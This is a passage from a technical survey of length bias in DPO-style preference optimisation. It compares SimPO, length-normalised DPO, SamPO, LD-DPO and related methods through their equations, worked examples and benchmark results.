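The constant $\gamma > 0$ is a target margin. The model gives the label more than a 50% probability only if the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\gamma$.

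The SimPO paper's main argument for its reward is that the reward matches how a model generates text, which depends on the policy's probabilities and not on a ratio to a reference model. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher mean log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by roughly 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

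The two losses are closer than they look. Splitting each log-ratio into its two log-probabilities turns length-normalised DPO into SimPO's loss with $\gamma$ replaced by

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

In DPO, the reference model sets a different margin for each pair, whereas SimPO uses one margin for all pairs. If the reference model already prefers the chosen answer, the policy has to prefer it more strongly than the reference model does.

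The values of $\beta$ are not comparable with those for ordinary DPO. Meng and colleagues mostly used values from 2 to 2.5. For a 200-token answer, $\beta = 2$ is equivalent to 0.01 per token, which is at the bottom of the range they searched for DPO.

### What division does to the gradient

The gradient of SimPO's loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[s_\theta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

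where $s_\theta = \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\big)$ is the weight of the pair. DPO's gradient has the same form without the two divisions and with a different weight.

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. DPO gives every token in the pair the same weight, so the longer answer can have up to four times as much influence on the update. Dividing each answer's score by its length gives both answers the same total weight, but each token in the shorter answer then counts four times as much as each token in the longer one. Meng and colleagues suggest that without this division, long answers dominate DPO training.

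Length-normalised DPO makes the same change to the token weights. Like DPO, it gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. SimPO's initial weights depend on the mean log-probability per token that the starting model gives each answer. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair whose answers have equal means starts with a weight of 0.73. If the mean is −1.3 for the chosen answer and −0.8 for the rejected one, the weight is 0.88. If these values are swapped, it is 0.50.

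### Why a mean is not a length penalty

Unlike a length penalty, a mean can rise or fall as an answer gets longer. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate the incentive.

Suppose a 100-token answer has a mean log-probability of −1.0 per token. Adding 100 very predictable tokens at −0.2 each, such as a restatement of the question and a polite closing, lowers the sum from −100 to −120 but raises the mean to −0.6. With $\beta = 2$, SimPO's reward, which is $\beta$ times the mean, rises from −2.0 to −1.2, although the answer is twice as long and no more informative. If the extra tokens were surprising, such as names and figures at −2.0 each, the mean would fall to −1.5. SimPO's reward is therefore higher for more predictable text, regardless of length.

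Length-normalised DPO doesn't create this incentive in the same form, because the reference model also gives such padding a high probability. Suppose the original 100 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.02 each and 100 tokens of padding have a log-ratio of zero. Adding the padding halves the mean log-ratio to 0.01 and leaves DPO's sum unchanged. Padding still raises the mean if training has increased the log-probability of its tokens by more, on average, than that of the original tokens.

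As with R-DPO, the policy cannot lower its loss by changing the training answers, so the incentive can affect length only through which pairs training emphasises and how the policy generalises from them. The incentive would act more directly if a developer used SimPO's reward to rank newly sampled answers, as DICE does with the summed implicit reward.

### Length and quality in the original experiments

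Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two settings. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setting, they started from an existing chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, as ranked by the reward model PairRM.

| AlpacaEval | Characters, start → DPO → SimPO | Length-controlled win rate (%), DPO → SimPO | Raw win rate (%), DPO → SimPO |
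|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 914 → 1,477 → 1,868 | 15.1 → 21.5 | 12.5 → 20.8 |
| Mistral Instruct | 1,676 → 1,808 → 2,193 | 26.8 → 32.1 | 24.9 → 34.8 |
| Llama Base | 1,082 → 1,585 → 1,795 | 18.2 → 22.0 | 15.5 → 20.3 |
| Llama Instruct | 1,920 → 1,883 → 1,825 | 40.3 → 44.7 | 37.9 → 40.5 |

SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four.

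Meng and colleagues nevertheless say that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. In their own results for Mistral Instruct, however, the raw rate is higher. The comparison is also a poor test, because the gap between the two rates depends mainly on whether the answers are longer or shorter than the baseline model's. SimPO doubled the length of Mistral Base's answers, and the length-controlled rate was still higher.

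The evidence that SimPO improves quality is stronger. Its length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. SimPO also had a higher win rate than DPO in every setting on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions, although Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

The best evidence that SimPO can produce shorter answers without making them worse comes from Meng and colleagues' experiments with Llama Instruct. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger reward model (ArmoRM), DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's averaged 2,000.

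### Separating normalisation from the other changes

Unlike DPO, SimPO normalises by length, includes a margin and uses no reference model. Meng and colleagues tested several combinations of these features on the two Mistral models. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and, where they report it, the average number of characters.

| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
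|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5%, 1,477 | 26.8%, 24.9%, 1,808 |
| DPO with normalisation | 21.0%, 17.7% | 21.7%, 20.9% |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 15.2%, 12.1% | 23.0%, 24.6% |
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8%, 1,868 | 32.1%, 34.8%, 2,193 |
| SimPO without normalisation | 11.9%, 13.2%, 2,345 | 19.1%, 19.7%, 2,067 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8%, 14.3% | 30.9%, 34.2% |

Removing normalisation from SimPO did the most damage. Mistral Base's answers became 26% longer and its length-controlled win rate fell by 9.6 points. Mistral Instruct's win rate fell by 13 points even though its AlpacaEval answers became 6% shorter. On Arena-Hard, both models' answers became over 20% longer. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages, so some of the extra length that normalisation prevents is degenerate text rather than ordinary verbosity.

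SimPO needs length normalisation because it has no reference model. Without normalisation, it would compare summed log-probabilities, which are usually lower for longer answers because each token's log-probability is negative. For example, if a 200-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one both average −1.0 per token, their sums are −200 and −100. To rank them correctly, the policy has to raise the chosen answer's average above −0.5 or push the rejected one's below −2.0. If the shorter answer had been chosen instead, the ranking would already be correct by a wide margin, and the pair would contribute almost nothing to training. The policy would therefore learn mostly from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen.

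DPO avoids this problem without dividing by length, because its implicit rewards all start at zero regardless of answer length. Normalisation in SimPO therefore mostly fixes a problem caused by removing the reference model, and its benefit there is little evidence of what it would do for DPO.

Length-normalising DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.9 points for Mistral Base but lowered it by 5.1 for Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because UltraFeedback's chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, while the pairs sampled for Mistral Instruct had answers of similar length. That explanation is plausible but rests on two models. They don't report answer lengths for normalised DPO, so this experiment cannot show whether normalisation made answers shorter.

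The source of SimPO's lead over DPO also differs between the models. For Mistral Base, adding length normalisation to DPO brought it within half a point of SimPO. For Mistral Instruct, length-normalised DPO scored more than 10 points below SimPO, while SimPO without a margin came within about a point of the full method. Removing the reference model seems to have mattered most for Mistral Instruct.

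Adding only the margin to DPO did not help with Mistral Base and hurt performance with Mistral Instruct. Removing the margin from SimPO lowered performance by 4.7 points for Mistral Base and 1.2 for Mistral Instruct, which is consistent with their best margins of 1.6 and 0.3. As Meng and colleagues increased the margin, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose at first and then fell.

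Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO over two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, or twelve combinations, and DPO over three values of $\beta$. They also searched four learning rates for each method. The wider search gave SimPO more chances of a good benchmark result, so some of its lead in all of these comparisons may come from selection.

### Knowledge and mathematics

The gains in win rate did not carry over to mathematics.

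| Accuracy (%), start → DPO → SimPO | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 60.1 → 58.5 → 59.2 | 28.1 → 21.8 → 22.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 60.4 → 60.5 → 60.5 | 40.5 → 40.3 → 35.3 |
| Llama Base | 64.9 → 64.3 → 64.0 | 46.3 → 38.7 → 31.5 |
| Llama Instruct | 67.1 → 66.9 → 65.6 | 68.7 → 49.8 → 50.7 |

SimPO barely changed MMLU scores but lowered GSM8K accuracy in every setting, by 5 to 18 points. DPO did about as badly with two of the models and less badly with the other two. These tests don't include SimPO without length normalisation, so they can't show whether normalisation contributed to the losses. It is clearly not the only cause, because DPO, which doesn't normalise by length, lost almost 19 points with Llama Instruct.

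The learning rate had a large effect on both the AlpacaEval win rate and accuracy on other benchmarks. After users complained that the released Llama models had become worse at specific skills, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama Instruct at lower learning rates and tested it without worked examples in the prompt. The released model had a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%, but its accuracy had fallen from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU. At half the learning rate, accuracy was 77.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on MMLU, but the win rate was 44.6%, so choosing by AlpacaEval alone would have favoured the model that had lost accuracy.

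Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO. Its accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU after SimPO stayed within a percentage point of the starting model's. Meng and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

The SimPO paper also tests adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, as ordinary fine-tuning does. For Llama Instruct, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

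### Later comparisons

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, retrained SimPO on both Mistral models and got lower scores than those published. The length-controlled win rate was 17.7% instead of 21.5% for Mistral Base, and 29.7% instead of 32.1% for Mistral Instruct. SimPO still beat DPO's published scores, but its lead shrank by about half. Li and colleagues did not retrain DPO, so their set-up might have lowered DPO's scores as well.

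Their own method, LMPO, keeps SimPO's normalised reward and makes the margin depend on length. For each answer it computes

$$p(y) = \exp\left(\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}\cdot\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\right)$$

and for each pair it sets the margin from

$$m = \big(1-p(y_w)\big)\Big(1-\big(p(y_w)-p(y_l)\big)^5\Big)$$

before rescaling $m$ by its mean and standard deviation over training.

Suppose one answer has 300 tokens and the other 100, and both average −1.0 per token. Then $m$ is 0.48 if the longer answer is the chosen one and 0.87 if the shorter one is. LMPO therefore requires a wider gap when the shorter answer is chosen, much as R-DPO does. SimPO's loss has no such preference about length.

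With LMPO, AlpacaEval answers were 25% shorter than with the retrained SimPO for Mistral Base and 20% shorter for Mistral Instruct. The length-controlled win rate rose by 3.2 points for Mistral Base and stayed level for Mistral Instruct, while the raw win rate fell by 1.6 and 3.7 points respectively. Llama Base's answers became 12% shorter on AlpacaEval but 27% longer on Arena-Hard, and the length of Llama Instruct's answers hardly changed on either. These results suggest that answers could still be shortened after SimPO's normalisation, at least with Mistral, but also that LMPO does not control length reliably.

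Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate a much smaller benefit from normalisation for SimPO. Their paper, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, proposes RMiPO, which keeps SimPO's reward but sets each pair's margin according to how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer. They also ran RMiPO and several other methods without normalisation. SimPER and α-DPO use the mean log-probability too.

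| Win rates with → without normalisation (%) | Mistral Instruct, length-controlled | Mistral Instruct, raw | Llama Instruct, length-controlled | Llama Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 → 30.5 | 34.8 → 38.2 | 44.7 → 42.4 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
| α-DPO | 32.3 → 32.0 | 32.6 → 38.4 | 46.6 → 44.4 | 38.1 → 42.6 |
| SimPER | 37.8 → 28.5 | 39.5 → 34.6 | 48.5 → 41.7 | 45.7 → 40.2 |
| RMiPO | 38.1 → 33.7 | 37.0 → 38.8 | 49.1 → 44.4 | 46.3 → 43.1 |

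Without normalisation, the length-controlled win rate fell in all eight cases, but the raw win rate rose in four. This suggests that the answers were longer, although Liao and colleagues do not report their lengths.

Removing length normalisation from SimPO on Mistral Instruct lowered the length-controlled win rate by only 1.6 points, whereas Meng and colleagues had measured a fall of 13 on the same model. The comparison is flawed, though, because the normalised SimPO scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues published, and so probably come from the earlier paper rather than new training runs. Ordinary DPO never divides by length, so it should score about the same in both sets of results. It did with Llama (40.3% and 40.2%), but with Mistral it scored 26.8% in one and 20.3% in the other. Normalisation can't explain that 6.5-point gap, which is larger than most of the differences in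 the table.

In Zhao and colleagues' results for the newer Qwen2.5-7B, given earlier, SimPO's answers were about a third shorter than DPO's when both used labels from an ordinary reward model, but SimPO's length-controlled win rate was about five points lower. Correcting the reward model for length shortened SimPO's answers further, so normalising the loss had not removed the length preference that came from the labels.

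### Can the policy cheat by stopping early?

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that normalisation replaces one exploit with another. They base this on UltraFeedback answers, whose mean log-probability per token rose with length under two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Meng and colleagues' data, answer length and mean log-probability per token were also positively correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.34 after SimPO and a similar one for the starting model.

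If shorter coherent answers have lower means, then shortening a rejected answer can lower its mean and so reduce the loss. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a policy could learn to end poor answers early without learning what makes them poor. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture that uncertainty per token falls as some coherent answers get longer.

Training could raise the probability of the end token, which marks where an answer stops, at earlier positions in the rejected answers, although the answers themselves stay the same length. If the policy gives the end token a 1% chance at each position in a rejected answer and training raises this to 20%, the tokens that actually follow become less probable. The answer's mean log-probability then falls by about 0.21, with no change in how the policy ranks the other tokens.

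But this route is also open to unnormalised losses, because the same change lowers the summed log-probability. The change also lowers the score of any chosen answer it spreads to, so it helps only if the policy can already partly distinguish poor answers from good ones. SimPO's answers were on average longer than the starting model's in three of four settings, so there is no sign of a general tendency to stop early, though the averages could hide some poor answers that end too soon.

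REFA's remedy is to penalise early stopping directly. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\cdot\max\big(0,\; T-|y|\big)$$

The sum covers all the answers to a prompt, good and bad. $P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)$ is the probability the policy gives to the end token where answer $y$ stops, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $T$ is the length of the longest answer to that prompt. For answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the penalties on the end-token probabilities are $200\lambda$, $100\lambda$ and zero.

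This term pushes towards longer answers. It penalises a concise, correct answer whenever another answer to the same prompt is longer, so the remedy could bring back the bias that normalisation was meant to remove. Gupta and colleagues also propose versions that steer answers towards a chosen token budget, which would suit a developer who wants shorter answers.

REFA's best result has the same pattern. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with REFA reached a raw win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaEval and a length-controlled rate of 52.2%. The SimPO version of that model released by Meng and colleagues scored 47.5% and 53.7%. REFA's raw rate is nearly 13 points higher and its length-controlled rate slightly lower, which would be expected if much of the gain came from longer answers. The comparison is rough because REFA trained over several rounds on new samples and contrasted groups of answers instead of pairs.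 These differences also mean that the headline scores do not isolate the effect of the end-token penalty.

### Why developers adopted it

Length-normalised DPO became popular through open training recipes, which publish their data and settings along with the model. The Allen Institute for AI used it for Tülu 3 (2024) after comparing several preference losses on benchmarks. The *Limite 1B* report gives length as the reason for using it.

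Researchers often cite both reasons for length normalisation. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) uses it in all its methods, citing a finding by Ahrabian and colleagues that it outperforms ordinary DPO and adding that it avoids length bias. The paper's experiments measure how often the policy gives the chosen answer a higher mean log-probability than the rejected one, so they do not test whether the policy writes shorter answers. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, also presents SimPO's normalisation as a way to stop models from writing longer but worse answers.

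A good benchmark score is a good reason to choose a loss, but it does not show that the loss shortens answers. Adding normalisation to DPO can also lower benchmark scores, as it did in Meng and colleagues' results with Mistral Instruct and in the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard results reported in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. A developer who adds normalisation to control length should compare answer lengths and task accuracy with those of a summed loss on the same data, tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss.

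## SamPO and LD-DPO: changing which tokens count

SamPO and LD-DPO, both from 2024, keep DPO's sum of token log-ratios but limit how much of the longer answer it includes, because every extra token adds a term to the sum regardless of what that token contributes to the answer. They differ in which tokens they leave out.

### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues proposed SamPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. For each preference pair, it works as follows:

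1. Compute the log-ratio of every token in both answers, as DPO does.
2. Take the shorter answer's length, $T = \min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$, and draw $T$ log-ratios at random from each answer.
3. Add up the drawn log-ratios and put the two sums into the DPO loss.

If $a_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ in answer $y$, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sets of drawn positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}a_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}a_t(y_l)\Big)\Big], \qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=T$$

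The shorter answer keeps all its tokens. In the first section's example, DPO gave a 400-token answer a reward of 0.8 and a 200-token answer 0.4, while SamPO gives both 0.4.

The longer answer's sum, averaged over many random draws, is $T$ times its mean log-ratio. SamPO is therefore close to length-normalised DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $T$, plus sampling noise. Lu and colleagues also tried a version without sampling, which multiplies each answer's mean by the average length of the two answers. They prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens.

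### Separating the data from the loss

To show that the loss itself depends on length, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They then used both losses to train the fine-tuned version of Tülu 2 13B on each subset and on the full dataset.

| Average accuracy on five tests (%) | DPO | SamPO |
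|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always chosen | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer always chosen | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The starting model scored 49.7%. Within each row, only the loss differs. SamPO scored almost the same as DPO when the longer answers were chosen, but nine points higher when the shorter ones were. Within each column, only the data differs. Training on the short-chosen subset instead of the long-chosen one lowered DPO's score by 10.4 points and SamPO's by 1.0, so most of the damage from the short-chosen data depended on how DPO counts tokens. Over half of DPO's drop came from IFEval, where its accuracy was 38% with the long-chosen subset and 6% with the short-chosen one.

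The experiment measures accuracy and gives no answer lengths, so it is only indirect evidence about verbosity. The paper's explanation also seems incomplete. According to the paper, DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen answer is longer, which gives such pairs more influence on training. But a pair's weight in DPO's gradient falls as its reward gap grows, which should reduce that influence. A simpler cause of the collapse may be the imbalance in token counts. If the rejected answer has 400 tokens and the chosen one 200, two thirds of the token terms in the update push probabilities down. A model trained only on such pairs could lose general ability, and SamPO equalises the token counts.

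### SamPO on the full dataset

In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B and Llama 3 8B Instruct on all of UltraFeedback. The table gives the average length of AlpacaEval answers in tokens, the length-controlled win rate, and average accuracy on the same five tests.

| | Tülu 2: tokens | Win rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Llama 3: tokens | Win rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
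| Starting model | 262 | 10.0 | 49.7 | 421 | 22.9 | 61.1 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 52.8 | 422 | 23.2 | 62.8 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 52.6 | 377 | 27.4 | 61.8 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 50.5 | 375 | 31.3 | 64.1 |
| Averaged DPO | 283 | 14.5 | 52.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 53.0 | 375 | 32.0 | 64.2 |

The table lists the paper's "length-normed DPO" baseline as R-DPO, because the paper cites Park and colleagues for it and sets their penalty $\alpha$. The baseline that actually normalises by length is the averaged version.

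SamPO's answers were 9% shorter than DPO's for Tülu and 11% shorter for Llama. Its raw win rates were also higher, at 11.8% against 10.7% for Tülu and 29.0% against 23.3% for Llama, so the gains do not depend on AlpacaEval's length correction. But Tülu's answers after SamPO were still 29% longer than before preference training. DPO had not lengthened Llama's answers, so SamPO's improvement there did not come from reducing length inflation. Most of SamPO's gain in accuracy over DPO with Llama came from IFEval.

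Lu and colleagues take the averaged version's lower scores as support for sampling. But the averaged version looks at least as good for a developer who mainly wants shorter answers, because its answers were 24% shorter than DPO's while its length-controlled win rate and accuracy were each within half a point. The two versions also scale the reward differently. For answers of 400 and 200 tokens, the averaged version multiplies the mean log-ratios by 300 and SamPO multiplies them by 200, which is equivalent to a 50% difference in $\beta$.

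SamPO's effect on length varies with $\beta$. After one epoch on Llama, answers averaged 317 tokens with $\beta = 0.01$ and 420 with $\beta = 0.1$, the latter about the same as the starting model's average. The 375-token figure in the table came from three epochs of training.

Another variant kept the tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of a random sample. Its length-controlled win rate on Tülu was 14.3%, slightly below DPO's. This is unsurprising because choosing the largest log-ratios favours longer answers again. The top 200 from a 400-token answer will usually add up to more than all 200 from a similar answer half as long.

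Unusually for this literature, Lu and colleagues repeated some of their training. They trained Llama with three random seeds, using a version of SamPO that also updates the reference model during training. The runs produced response lengths of 372 to 378 tokens and length-controlled win rates of 34.0% to 35.1%. They ran plain DPO only once, but its win rate was about 11 points lower, far outside that range.

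The results on older datasets are mixed. With Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's averaged 250. SamPO also had a higher win rate against the starting model (83%, compared with 74% for DPO). But answers were capped at 256 tokens, so most of DPO's were probably cut off. On TL;DR, SamPO again had the higher win rate (66%, compared with 61%), but its summaries were 29% longer than DPO's.

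The largest test used a model based on Qwen1.5 72B. Human annotators rated 78% of answers acceptable after SamPO and 72% after DPO, averaged over reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. The paper does not report how long these answers were.

### Discounting the end of the longer answer

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed LD-DPO, which decides by position. Tokens up to the shorter answer's length $T$ count in full, and later tokens count with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

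$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t=T+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty in R-DPO.) The shorter answer has no tokens beyond $T$, so its score doesn't change. With $\alpha = 1$ the method is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ tokens past the shorter answer's length don't count towards the score.

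The next table shows this calculation for answers of 200 and 400 tokens, again with a log-ratio of 0.02 per token and $\beta = 0.1$. The last column is the Bradley-Terry probability that the longer answer is better.

| $\alpha$ | Tokens counted in the longer answer | Its reward | Shorter answer's reward | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 + 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 55% |
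| 1 | 200 + 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |

Liu and colleagues justify the rule by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability. They find that the loss is more sensitive to the less probable answer, which is normally the longer one. This argument is weaker than it looks because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A given parameter adjustment changes a less probable answer's probability by a proportionally smaller amount, which cancels the extra sensitivity. The remaining, simpler argument is that a longer answer contributes more token terms.

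It is also unclear whether the discount applies to the reference model. The worked example discounts later tokens under both models, whereas the paper's formulas discount them only under the policy. Suppose the experiments followed the formulas literally, the last 200 tokens have a mean log-probability of −1.0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The longer answer would then start training with an implicit reward of 10 instead of 0. Pairs in which the longer answer won would have almost no weight, and pairs in which it lost would have nearly the maximum, as in R-DPO with a very strong penalty.

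One ablation with Llama 3 Instruct is consistent with that reading. Discounting only chosen answers shortened AlpacaEval answers from 393 tokens with DPO to 352, and discounting only rejected answers shortened them to 351. The second result is hard to explain if the discount only reduces token counts, because discounting long rejected answers should then weaken the push toward shorter answers.

### LD-DPO's results

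Liu and colleagues trained base and chat versions of three model families on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the average AlpacaEval answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate.

| | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 259, 8.8% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 484, 26.1% | 449, 28.2% |
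| Llama 3 8B, base | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 200, 14.6% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 368, 40.8% | 308, 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 187, 10.9% | 155, 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 399, 37.1% | 356, 40.9% |

LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's and slightly shorter than the starting model's in all six cases. Its length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 5.3 points higher than DPO's. Some of that gain could be an effect of length on the score. R-DPO is a fairer comparison because its answers were within 13 tokens of LD-DPO's in every case, and LD-DPO's win rate was still 1.9 to 4.7 points higher.

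Tuning may explain part of this lead. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO but list only one penalty for R-DPO. They also report no raw win rates for AlpacaEval and no repeated runs.

Other tests suggest that the shorter answers were no worse. On Arena-Hard, scored here without correcting for length, LD-DPO was level with DPO for the Llama chat models and 7.8 points ahead for Qwen2 Instruct, with answers 9% to 13% shorter. Its average accuracy on eight tests with known answers was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than DPO's. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, LD-DPO ranged from 0.6 points below DPO to 1.5 points above it.

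For the chat models, the best $\alpha$ was 0.3 with Llama 2, 0.5 with Llama 3 and 0.6 with Qwen2. When Liu and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 on Llama 3 Instruct, answers became much shorter. Below 0.5, answers got only slightly shorter and scores fell, which suggests that the discounted tokens carry some useful information. A separate team also chose an intermediate value, 0.3, when tuning $\alpha$ for *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025).

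### What each method discards

SamPO drops tokens from anywhere in the longer answer, whereas LD-DPO always discounts the end, which may contain the result of a calculation, a recommendation or a warning. Suppose the first 200 tokens of a 400-token answer have a log-ratio of 0.01 each, and the last 200, which contain a correct conclusion, have 0.03 each. LD-DPO would then discount tokens with the higher log-ratio.

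| Reward with $\beta = 0.1$ | Stronger second half | Stronger first half |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SamPO, on average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |

SamPO's average reward does not depend on where the good material appears in an answer, whereas LD-DPO gives the longer answer less credit when its good material comes late. With $\alpha = 0$, LD-DPO would also ignore a wrong result at the end of a long rejected solution, while still counting all of the shorter answer, including its conclusion.

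With random sampling, any single token in this example, such as a wrong digit, has only a 50% chance of counting in a given pass over the data. Redrawing the sample each epoch would give the token an 88% chance of counting at least once in three epochs, but its training signal would still be noisier than under LD-DPO.

The GSM8K results provide no evidence that LD-DPO damages conclusions in practice, but they are a weak test because the selected values of $\alpha$ were all above zero and UltraFeedback is a general dataset.

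*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) defends giving later tokens less weight, arguing from a token-level model of decision-making that early tokens can contribute more to preference optimisation. Its method, D²PO, multiplies the weight by a constant factor at each successive token. With the recommended factor of 0.98, the weights in a 200-token answer add up to about 49 and those in a 400-token answer to about 50, so the extra 200 tokens have little effect.

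### Independent tests

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested SamPO and D²PO on Mistral 7B Base. Its own method, POET, focuses on the beginning of each answer.

| AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1,569 |
| DPO with SamPO | 22.4 | 15.6 | 1,319 |
| DPO with D²PO | 15.1 | 14.8 | 1,925 |
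| DPO with POET | 24.7 | 17.7 | 1,401 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,777 |
| SimPO with SamPO | 19.6 | 17.6 | 1,789 |

This is the best replication of SamPO, since answers became 16% shorter and both win rates rose. Adding SamPO to SimPO changed almost nothing, as expected, because SimPO already uses a mean and a random sample has the same mean on average. The D²PO result is a problem for the shared diagnosis, because D²PO almost removes the effect of token counts on the loss, yet its answers were 23% longer than DPO's.

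Liu and colleagues (larger table above) found effects in the same direction as those in the SamPO paper, but smaller. SamPO's answers were 1% to 15% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 0.6 to 2.1 points higher.

Two papers from September 2026 argue that correcting length alone is not enough. *BA-DPO* reports that correcting a single attribute, as R-DPO and SamPO do, leaves another bias in place or replaces one shortcut with another. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used preference training to help a model recall facts learned from documents. The chosen answers were reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own, so the two differed in format and phrasing as well as length. About two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference answers on the facts, so plain DPO often made correct answers less likely because of their style.

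SamPO equalises the token counts but does not remove the length preference in the labels. A policy can still learn to write more when chosen answers are usually longer, or less when they are usually shorter. LD-DPO has the same limitation because it also keeps the original labels.

### Later token weights

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) puts these methods in one framework by assigning each token a weight and comparing the two answers' total weights. For answers of 400 and 200 tokens, the totals differ by 200 under DPO, by 100 under LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, and by zero under SamPO. The paper argues that such rules ignore how important each token is, and instead computes the weights with optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another.

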